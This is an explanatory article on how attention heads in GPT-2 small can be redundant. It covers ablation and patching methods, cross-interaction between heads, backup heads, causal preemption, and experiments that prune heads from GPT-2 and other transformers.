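# Redundancy among the attention heads that move information between tokens in GPT-2

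## How do attention heads move information between tokens, and how is a head's role tested?

Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one place in a text to another in a transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer has many heads, and their work can overlap. Loosely speaking, two heads are redundant when either can supply what the other does, so the model behaves much the same after losing one of them. Much of the research on this overlap uses GPT-2 small. Researchers use a handful of tests, in which they disable or overwrite a head and measure how the model's prediction changes. The results depend a good deal on the test.

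OpenAI released GPT-2 small, the first of the model's four sizes to appear, in February 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues list it at 117 million parameters (the numbers set during training) in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, but a note in OpenAI's code repository, in a copy hosted by DagsHub, corrects the count to 124 million. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total, according to *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of one task in this model by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). The label L9H9 means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero.

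The model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. It can take in up to 1,024 tokens, and at every position it predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers by adding a learned vector for the token to a learned vector for its position. This sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs first, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) adds its own. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (layer norm) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which produces one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

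*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier components have written to it. What a component writes stays there unless a later one writes its negative. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

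### What a single head computes

A head works in three steps. It multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_j$ at each source position $j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which in GPT-2 small reduces 768 numbers to 64. It then takes a weighted average of these values, with a weight $A_{ij}$ for how strongly the destination position $i$ attends to position $j$. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. In one line:

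$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. The sum stops at $i$ because each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The attention weights come from a different pair of matrices. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the destination and a key $W_K x_j$ at each source, and the dot product of the two gives a score:

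$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right)$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK matrix, and it decides where the head attends. (Both formulas leave out biases, layer norm and a constant by which GPT-2 divides the scores.)

Take the text "Mary met John. John thanked" and follow one head at the last position, where the model has to predict a name. Suppose that the OV matrix turns the vector of a name into one that raises the logit of that name by 4, and turns everything else into nothing useful. With made-up attention weights, the head's contribution looks like this:

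| Source token | Attention weight | Added to the "Mary" logit | Added to the "John" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0 |
| met | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| John | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| . | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| John | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| thanked | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The head pushes the prediction towards "Mary" by 2.2. Swapping the attention weights on "Mary" and the first "John" leaves the OV matrix unchanged, but the head then adds 0.4 to "Mary" and 3.0 to "John", pushing the prediction towards "John" by 2.6. Where a head attends and what it copies are separate properties, and changing either can change the prediction.

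Only the attention weights in these equations connect one position with another. The MLPs, the layer norms and the unembedding process each position's vector separately. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. It can learn at best which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLPs would not let it use earlier tokens, because an MLP at "thanked" receives only the vector at "thanked". Any information about Mary in that vector must have come through an attention head.

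### How one head builds on another

Because every component reads from the same residual stream, a head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can happen through the later head's keys, queries or values.

Composition through keys produces the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where GPT-2 splits the name into "N" and "athan" and confidently predicts "athan" at the end. In the simplest account, an early head at "athan" attends one step back and writes, in effect, "the previous token was N". A later head's query at the final "N" matches this information in the key at "athan", so the head attends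 there and copies "athan" to the output. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced the keys of the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 to two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11.

Composition through queries also changes where a head attends, but from the destination side. Wang and colleagues studied a task in which the model reads, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary". At the last position, four heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) write a signal about the repeated name. Later heads read this signal through their queries and so attend less to "John". The four heads themselves depend on composition through values, since they attend to the second "John" and move information that still earlier heads had written there. Composition through values changes what a head moves, not where it attends. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads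 chained in this way act like a single "virtual" head, because two successive moves of information amount to one.

So a head can matter a great deal without writing anything useful to the output itself.

### The logit difference

When a task has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, researchers usually test a head by tracking the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead in 99.3% of cases. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The mean probability of the right name was still only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

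Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures. The logits are approximately a sum of the components' outputs, so a component that adds 2 to a logit does so regardless of what the other components add. The same component might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels effects shared by both logits, such as that of a head that makes names in general more likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, a 2023 comparison of metrics and methods, also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

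The logit difference can mislead. If an experiment starts from a run in which the model strongly favours the wrong name, damage that flattens the whole prediction will lower that name's logit. The logit difference will then rise even though nothing has been repaired. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

### Ablation, and what to put in a head's place

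Ablation replaces a head's output with another value and then runs the rest of the model. But the later layers always receive some value, and no value in the model represents the absence of a head.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains what each kind of ablation removes by splitting a head's output on a given text into its average over a reference set of texts and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, which removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text drawn at random, so the later layers receive an ordinary-looking output from the wrong text.

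A head might add the same large vector to the residual stream whatever the text. That vector would carry no information about the text, but later components would have adapted to it, so setting it to zero (zero ablation) could badly damage the prediction. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) therefore uses mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. When the first-layer heads of its small model were ablated this way, the mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their outputs hardly depend on the input. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to zero ablation and report that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

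Mean ablation requires choosing a reference set, and whatever is constant across that set survives the ablation. Every sentence in the Mary-and-John task contains a repeated name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve a head's information about grammar.

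The damage an ablation does depends partly on what replaces the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. An ablation deletes information about the text, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting information about some other text or a combination of signals that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage and use it as the replacement. A constant carries no information about the current text, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

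They then ran the methods on each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. They measured damage as how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
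|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over the task's sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Output on a random other sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

The best constant does the least damage by definition, so the finding is how large the gap is. For the median component, roughly nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation did not come from lost information. The ranking also changes, so researchers who used zero ablation would identify a different set of important heads than those who used a counterfactual.

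Other studies found smaller differences between ablation methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads that mattered most for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model from Meta. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a gap well within the spread between repeated runs. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines heads that map a word such as "Monday" to the next in its series, and reports a score for that behaviour of 27% under mean ablation and 30% under resample ablation. Both studies looked at heads already known to be important, where the effect of losing information is presumably much larger than the side effects of the replacement. Li and Janson's median component is an ordinary one, so side effects may account for most of the measured effect. If that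 is the explanation, the choice of replacement matters most for heads with small or doubtful roles.

### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching is a more targeted test. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect and copies a head's output from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that respond to the landmark, and copying them from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that respond to the language. The test misses components that respond identically to both prompts. In the Mary-and-John sentences, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer, so patching locates the components that represent which name it is. Changing it to "Alice" instead removes the repetition, so patching locates the components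 that respond to repeated names.

The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising puts values from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. It is resample ablation with a chosen prompt instead of a random one. Denoising puts values from the clean run into the corrupted run and shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and they show why with a toy circuit in which component C depends on components A and B.

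If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, because B is still intact, but denoising either one restores it. A researcher who runs only one test will therefore miss components in one of the two cases.

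In denoising, patching a single late component can restore the behaviour, because its clean activation already reflects the clean outputs of everything before it. The result shows that all the necessary information passes through that component, but not how it got there.

Testing every head takes a separate run for each one, and many more if the researcher also varies positions and prompts. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to approximate the results of these runs, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains.

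### Direct effect, total effect and path patching

When researchers ablate or patch a head in the ordinary way, every later component recomputes its output from an altered residual stream. They therefore measure the total effect, which combines the head's own contribution with all the changes downstream. The direct effect is only what the head's own write to the residual stream adds to the output. For example, suppose the made-up head that pushes towards Mary by 2.2 is in a model with a logit difference of 3.5. If nothing later reacted, zeroing the head would leave 1.3. If the experiment gives 2.5 instead, the total effect is 1.0, and later components must be contributing 1.2 more than before. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A head like L4H11, which matters to the induction heads through their keys, can have a large total effect and almost no direct one.

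Path patching separates the two. Wang and colleagues introduced it, and their version measures the effect of a chosen head on a chosen receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head set to its value from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, but let the MLPs recompute.
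3. Record what the receiver would take in under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver only, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits. The MLPs recompute in step 2, so "direct" includes influence that passes through MLPs and excludes only influence through other heads. Direct logit attribution, a stricter method, projects the head's output straight onto the logits, as in the table for "Mary met John". The two methods can give different numbers for the same head.

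Path patching can also distinguish arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths, so that it can test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds a different text into all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should not change. They tested the simple account of induction heads this way in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. The account scored 28.2%, where 0% is no better than claiming that the induction heads do not matter and 100% is a perfect match. The score rose to 48.6% when they also let other first-layer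 heads pass along information about the tokens that the account already named.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections thought to carry out a given behaviour, such as completing the Mary-and-John sentences. Researchers run a circuit alone by ablating everything outside it. They judge it by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, and its completeness, which is whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both.

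The replacement value also matters here. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried zero and mean ablation on the components outside the circuit, and found that the circuit needed more components to perform well with zero ablation.

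## What does it mean for two heads to be redundant?

When a researcher ablates a head and the logit difference barely moves, there are several possible reasons. The head may do nothing for the task. Another head may already do the same job, so that one of the two is surplus. Or another head may start doing the job only once the first is gone. Researchers call the head redundant in all of these cases, and the word covers at least four different claims:

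- A head is removable at no cost. This is an observation about one ablation and leaves open why there was no cost.
- Two heads share a job additively. Each supplies part of the push towards the right answer, and the model loses that part along with the head.
- Two heads each supply enough alone. Both write the answer all the time, though the model could manage with either.
- One head is dormant until the other fails. It contributes nothing in the intact model and takes over after an ablation.

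Serial dependence is different from redundancy. In the simple account of induction, the later head cannot find the right token without the output of a previous-token head, and neither head can replace the other.

### Cross-interaction

Ablating two heads separately and then together tells most of these cases apart. Write $D(A)$ for the damage from ablating head A, meaning the drop in the logit difference or some other measure of the output, and $D(A,B)$ for the damage from ablating both heads at once. The cross-interaction is

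$$X(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

It is also the change in one head's effect once the other is gone, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out. Regrouping the terms shows why:

$$X(A,B) = \left[D(A,B) - D(A)\right] - D(B)$$

The bracket is the damage from ablating B after A has been ablated, and $D(B)$ is the damage from ablating B in the intact model. A positive value means that B matters more without A.

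A toy model with two heads always outputs 1 when both heads are intact. Its readout adds the heads' outputs and caps the sum at 1, except in the serial version, where it multiplies them. Ablating a head sets its output to 0.

| Arrangement | What the heads write | Damage: A | Damage: B | Damage: both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle B | A writes 1, B writes 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
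| Additive halves | Each writes 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Capped pair | Each writes 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Dormant B | A writes 1, B writes 1 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Serial pair | Each writes 1, readout is the product | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the capped pair, each head writes 1, and the readout caps the sum of 2 at 1. Removing either head leaves a sum of 1, so the readout stays the same. In the dormant case, A writes 1 and B writes 0, but B writes 1 if A is removed. The three ablations give exactly the same numbers in both cases.

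The additive halves have a cross-interaction of 0 even though both heads do the same job, because neither can make up for the other. The serial pattern has real examples in the Mary-and-John task, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired the four heads that write the signal about the repeated name with nine earlier heads that help detect the repetition. All 36 pairs had negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, so the dependence was strong in some pairs and close to zero in others.

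Whether two heads count as redundant can depend on the output measure. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes Jane and Julie, who each give Bob half a lethal dose of poison. The doses add, but Bob either lives or dies. Leaving out either dose saves him, so the three effects are all 1 and the cross-interaction is −1, as in the serial pair. If 40% of the combined dose were enough to kill him, either half would do and the cross-interaction would be +1. Similarly, when a researcher scores GPT-2 by whether it picks the right name, two heads whose effects add can look interdependent or interchangeable, depending on how close the model is to changing its answer. The logit difference largely avoids this problem.

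A positive cross-interaction doesn't prove redundancy either. Suppose A writes 1 and B, on reading A's signal, writes −0.5, so the intact output is 0.5. Removing A lowers the output by 0.5, removing B raises it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.5. The cross-interaction is therefore +0.5, even though B could never replace A. A test for redundancy should check whether ablating B does damage once A is gone, which it doesn't in this example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive values for all eight pairs that combine one of the four signal heads with one of two late heads that push towards the wrong name.

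Testing pairs may also not be enough. If three heads each write 1 and the output is capped at 1, removing any two leaves the output at 1, so all three pairwise cross-interactions are 0. The output falls only when all three are removed. The general formula in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* covers groups of any size, and here it assigns the whole loss to a three-way term.

### Telling a capped pair from a dormant head

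The capped pair and the dormant head give the same ablation results but work differently. In the capped pair, B writes the answer on every prompt and is part of how the intact model works. The dormant B plays no part until someone intervenes on A, so an explanation of the intact model could reasonably leave it out.

One test is to measure B's direct contribution to the answer in the intact model, before the cap applies. This contribution is 1 for the capped B and 0 for the dormant B.

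The other test is to freeze B. The researcher records what B writes in the intact model, ablates A, and then holds B at the recorded value while everything else recomputes. In the capped pair the recorded value is 1, so the output stays at 1. In the dormant case it is 0, and the output falls to 0 because B can no longer respond to the loss of A. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, express this as a score, where $Y$ is the output:

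$$\text{repair}(B \mid A) = Y(\text{ablate } A) - Y(\text{ablate } A,\ \text{freeze } B)$$

The capped B scores 0 and the dormant B scores 1. If B instead writes 0.3 in the intact model and 1 once A is removed, it scores 0.7, which is the part of the rescue that B added in response.

A researcher can't tell a dormant backup from a capped pair by ablation damage alone, even when ablating A does some damage and ablating B does none. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup heads seem to make up only part of a loss, and they cite earlier work that put the share at about 70%. At that share, the dormant case gives damages of 0.3 for A, 0 for B and 1 for both. A capped pair in which A writes 1 and B always writes 0.7 gives the same three numbers. Freezing B after ablating A still separates the two cases, since the output is 0.7 in the capped pair and 0 in the dormant case.

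"Dormant" is ambiguous. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model (a head's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the damage from ablating the head) cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Their proof constructs a backup whose activation is 1 throughout, while the primary head's signal cancels the backup's influence on the output. They call this backup perfectly dormant because ablating it changes nothing. But it behaves like the capped B in the toy model, and freezing it at its intact value would not change the output. This is because the freezing test detects changes in what a head writes, but not in how much the rest of the model uses it.

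### Overdetermination and preemption

Single-head ablation is a version of the legal but-for test, under which A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when a second cause would have produced the outcome anyway.

In the standard example of redundant causation, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, either would have been enough, and the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle a moment later. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test she did not cause it to break. The capped pair is a case of overdetermination, and the dormant head is a case of preemption.

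Preemption can happen at different points, which helps clarify the ambiguous term "dormant". Billy throws his rock, but there is no bottle left to hit. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a lender rejects Alice because of her gender and so never checks her credit, which was bad enough to get her rejected anyway. The dormant B in the table is like the credit check that never happened, while the backup that Gong and colleagues construct is more like Billy's rock.

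*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) corrects the but-for test by allowing other facts to be held as they actually were. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first, so Billy's doesn't hit it. If we hold that last fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding B at 0 after ablating A is the same step. If both rocks hit together, holding Billy's hit fixed doesn't help, because his rock breaks the bottle anyway. The definition then treats the two throws jointly as the cause and each throw as part of it. In the toy model, A is therefore the cause of the output in the dormant case, and A and B together are the cause in the capped pair.

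The result depends on what the researcher freezes. Under Halpern's definition, the researcher freezes whether Billy's rock hits, not whether he throws it. If only the throw were frozen, the bottle would still break. For the same reason, freezing a head's output fails to reveal a backup that was writing all along.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that freezing everything off a path isolates causation along that path. Path patching does much the same when it measures a direct effect by holding the other heads at their original values. In the dormant case, the main head has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.

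Some cases fit neither label well. Dyrkolbotn also considers a case in which Julie gives Bob a lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one. Jane's dose is a cause of his death under two earlier definitions by Halpern and Judea Pearl, but not under Halpern's modified definition. Jane's dose is like a head that writes 0.5 alongside another that writes 1, when their combined output is capped at 1. Ablating the weaker head has no effect in the intact model, but once the other head is gone, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. Reporting both effects is probably more useful than deciding whether the head counts as a cause.

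Mueller classifies the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small as a case of preemption, but says that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add, so each one has a measurable effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls causal overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but it uses the term interchangeably with redundancy, so the disagreement may be mostly about words.

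GPT-2's design somewhat supports Mueller's caution. Heads' direct contributions to the logits roughly add up, with no hard cap on their sum. A cap is more plausible where a later component takes input from both heads and its response levels off. For example, an attention weight cannot exceed 1, however strong the signals that produce it.

Two components can also overlap on some texts but not others. Mueller imagines one that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of texts, the two detectors might have nearly the same effect, and a researcher who tested only those texts would mistake them for duplicates.

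### AND gates, OR gates and patching

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements as logic gates. A component that needs both heads is an AND gate, which is the serial pair, and a component that needs only one is an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an ADDER gate for heads whose contributions sum. Either noising or denoising finds every head in an ADDER gate, but finding them all requires noising for an AND gate and denoising for an OR gate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs examples of the OR case in which patching any one component is enough to produce the behaviour and ablating any one is harmless.

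Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too. This works for noising, but in the toy model it fails for denoising. Copying B's value from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the output if B is capped, because B wrote 1 in the clean run, but not if B is dormant, because it wrote 0. Denoising therefore finds both heads of a capped pair but only the main head when the other is dormant.

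Researchers can get around this by forcing a value into the head that it didn't have in the clean run. Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, and setting the dormant B to 1 would restore the output. This risks false positives, since many heads could presumably shift the output if given large enough values.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compute an interaction score for single heads, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Its sign is opposite to that of the cross-interaction. For either head of the capped pair, noising does no damage and denoising restores 1, so the score is −1. For either head of the serial pair, noising does damage of 1 and denoising restores nothing, so the score is +1. The score compares a head's effect in an otherwise clean run with its effect in an otherwise corrupted one, so it doesn't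 show which other head is involved. The dormant B scores 0, the same as an idle head, and the difference between them appears only after the researcher ablates A.

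## How many heads can be removed before GPT-2 gets worse?

Researchers can remove about a tenth of GPT-2 small's heads with almost no harm to the model if they search carefully for which ones to remove, but removing a tenth at random can more than double its perplexity. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It equals 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal per token, in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

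Studies that remove large numbers of heads measure a general score of this kind rather than a single behaviour. The best-known early ones date from 2019 and tested models other than GPT-2.

### Translation models and BERT

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested BERT, a Google model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a transformer that translates English into French. They set heads to zero in the trained models without retraining them.

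The first test removed one head at a time from the translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 removals made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, and in 4 of those 8 cases BLEU improved. The intact model scored 36.05, and the most harmful single removal lowered the score by 0.53.

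They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important. To rank the heads, they gave each one a switch $\xi_h$ that multiplies its output, and measured how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value matters because a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others would otherwise score close to zero. Removing heads by this ranking did not noticeably reduce performance until 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone. After that, performance dropped sharply. BERT could lose more heads on some other tasks, up to 60% when classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

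Removing many heads together can do much more damage than their individual effects suggest. The 96 single-head changes in the encoder add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so if the effects were additive, the model would translate better with no encoder self-attention at all. But when Michel and colleagues pruned these heads to 20% of their original number, BLEU fell to around 30. Some heads may stand in for each other, as in the capped pair. The side effects of zero ablation could also cause part of the damage.

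Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. Their English-to-Russian translation model has 48 encoder heads. They attached a gate to each one and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so the encoder could adapt as it lost heads. With 10 heads left, the model was within 0.15 BLEU of the original. On film subtitles, which are shorter and easier to translate, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

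Because of this extra training, Voita and colleagues measured how few heads a model needs when the remaining heads can adapt, whereas Michel and colleagues measured which heads can be removed from an existing model. Voita and colleagues observed some of this adaptation directly. As the number of heads fell, heads that had mostly attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. A head can therefore be removable in their experiment even if no other head had the same function beforehand.

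The heads that can be removed after training still seem to have helped during it. Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention in the subtitle model, cutting the number of heads from 144 to 28, and BLEU fell from 32.4 to 32.27. A model trained from scratch with the same 28 heads reached only 31.84.

### Removing heads from GPT-2

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measured the average surprisal on a 41-sentence story by Hans Christian Andersen. For 95% of the heads, the average changed by less than 0.1 bit, or about 7% in perplexity at most. The main exception was L0H10, whose removal raised the average surprisal from 5.47 to 7.27 bits and perplexity from about 44 to about 154.

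The same study removed 18 randomly chosen heads at once, repeated this for 100 random draws, and found that surprisal at the verbs of a set of test sentences rose by 1.89 bits on average. Most heads hardly matter alone, but their small effects could add up to a similar increase without any redundancy. If 18 heads each raised surprisal by just under 0.1 bit, together they would raise it by almost 1.8 bits, and about one draw in eight would include L0H10. The single-head and 18-head results also come from different texts, so they don't show whether the heads are redundant or merely have small effects.

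The damage from pruning depends heavily on how the researcher picks the heads. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) removed 10% of the heads from several models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2 small, 10% is about 14 heads.

| How the heads were chosen | GPT-2 small: change in perplexity | GPT-2 medium: change in perplexity |
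|---|---|---|
| At random (five draws) | +159% (± 203) | +14% (± 7) |
| Smallest weights | +862% | +95% |
| Lowest damage predicted from gradients (Taylor) | +13% | +8% |
| Greedy search | +4.7% | +7.6% |
| Bandit search (UCB variant) | +1.3% | +1.7% |

A bandit search tries out removals, measures the damage, and spends more of its remaining trials on the choices that look best so far. The gradient method is close to the score that Michel and colleagues used. In the small model, it does much better than chance, but removing the heads it chooses still does ten times as much damage as removing those the bandit search chooses. The number of heads that seem removable therefore depends partly on how well the method finds them. Choosing the heads with the smallest weights was worse than choosing at random, which suggests that some heads with small weights are essential.

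*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* gives a milder picture. This 2026 study scored GPT-2's heads by a pairwise version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It then pruned the lowest-scoring heads and measured perplexity on school mathematics problems:

| Share of heads removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
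| 5% | 30.1 |
| 10% | 31.6 |
| 20% | 33.4 |
| 20%, chosen at random | about 38 |

The random result is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. Removing a fifth of the heads at random raised perplexity by only 34% in this study. In the others, removing a tenth raised it by 159% on WikiText-2, and removing an eighth nearly quadrupled it at the test verbs. The different texts may explain some of this. But this study also deserves less weight because it reports that pruning 10% typically removes two heads per layer, which would be 24 heads, or 17%.

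Larger versions of GPT-2 seem to tolerate losing a larger share of their heads. In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) masked growing shares of heads in all four sizes of GPT-2 to imitate the language of people with dementia. They measured perplexity on healthy people's descriptions of a picture. In the small model, each equal increase in the share of masked heads multiplied perplexity by a similar factor. In the large and XL models, perplexity stayed fairly flat until 40 to 50% of the heads were masked, then climbed steeply.

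At each step, Li and colleagues masked equal numbers of the most and the least important heads, so these are not ordinary pruning curves. The small model lost its most important heads at the start, and its straight line therefore can't show how many spare heads it has. The paper's figures of 9% for the small model and 90% for XL are the shares of heads masked when the model best helped to distinguish patients' speech from that of healthy people, not the shares that the models can lose without harm.

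Even in GPT-2 XL, it matters which heads are removed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found sets of heads whose removal preserved or improved perplexity on Wikipedia text, but random pruning raised perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82.

Other model families also tolerate some pruning but can deteriorate suddenly. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) reports perplexities of 18.5, 27.9 and 152 for Meta's OPT-6.7B after removing 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the heads. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports a performance drop of only 1.8% in the much larger LLaMA-3-70B after dropping layers to make the model 43.4% faster.

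### Why layer 0 is fragile

Removing L0H10, a head in the first layer, raised surprisal at the test verbs by 2.79 bits, more than removing 18 random heads did. Damage in the first layer can spread furthest because every later layer uses its output. The experiment used zero ablation, which may have inflated the figure.

Li and colleagues' importance ranking for GPT-2 small, based on gradients during fine-tuning, supports the same conclusion. Ranks run from 0 to 143, with 0 presumably the most important. L0H10 has rank 0, and five of the top ten heads are in layer 0. But L0H0 has rank 121, so not every head in that layer is important.

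The pattern may not hold in other sizes. In GPT-2 medium, the top two heads in the same ranking, L23H6 and L23H5, are both in the last layer. If the small model has a few indispensable heads, that would also help explain why random pruning varied so much there and so little in medium, because removing even one of them would severely damage the model.

### What a small loss can hide

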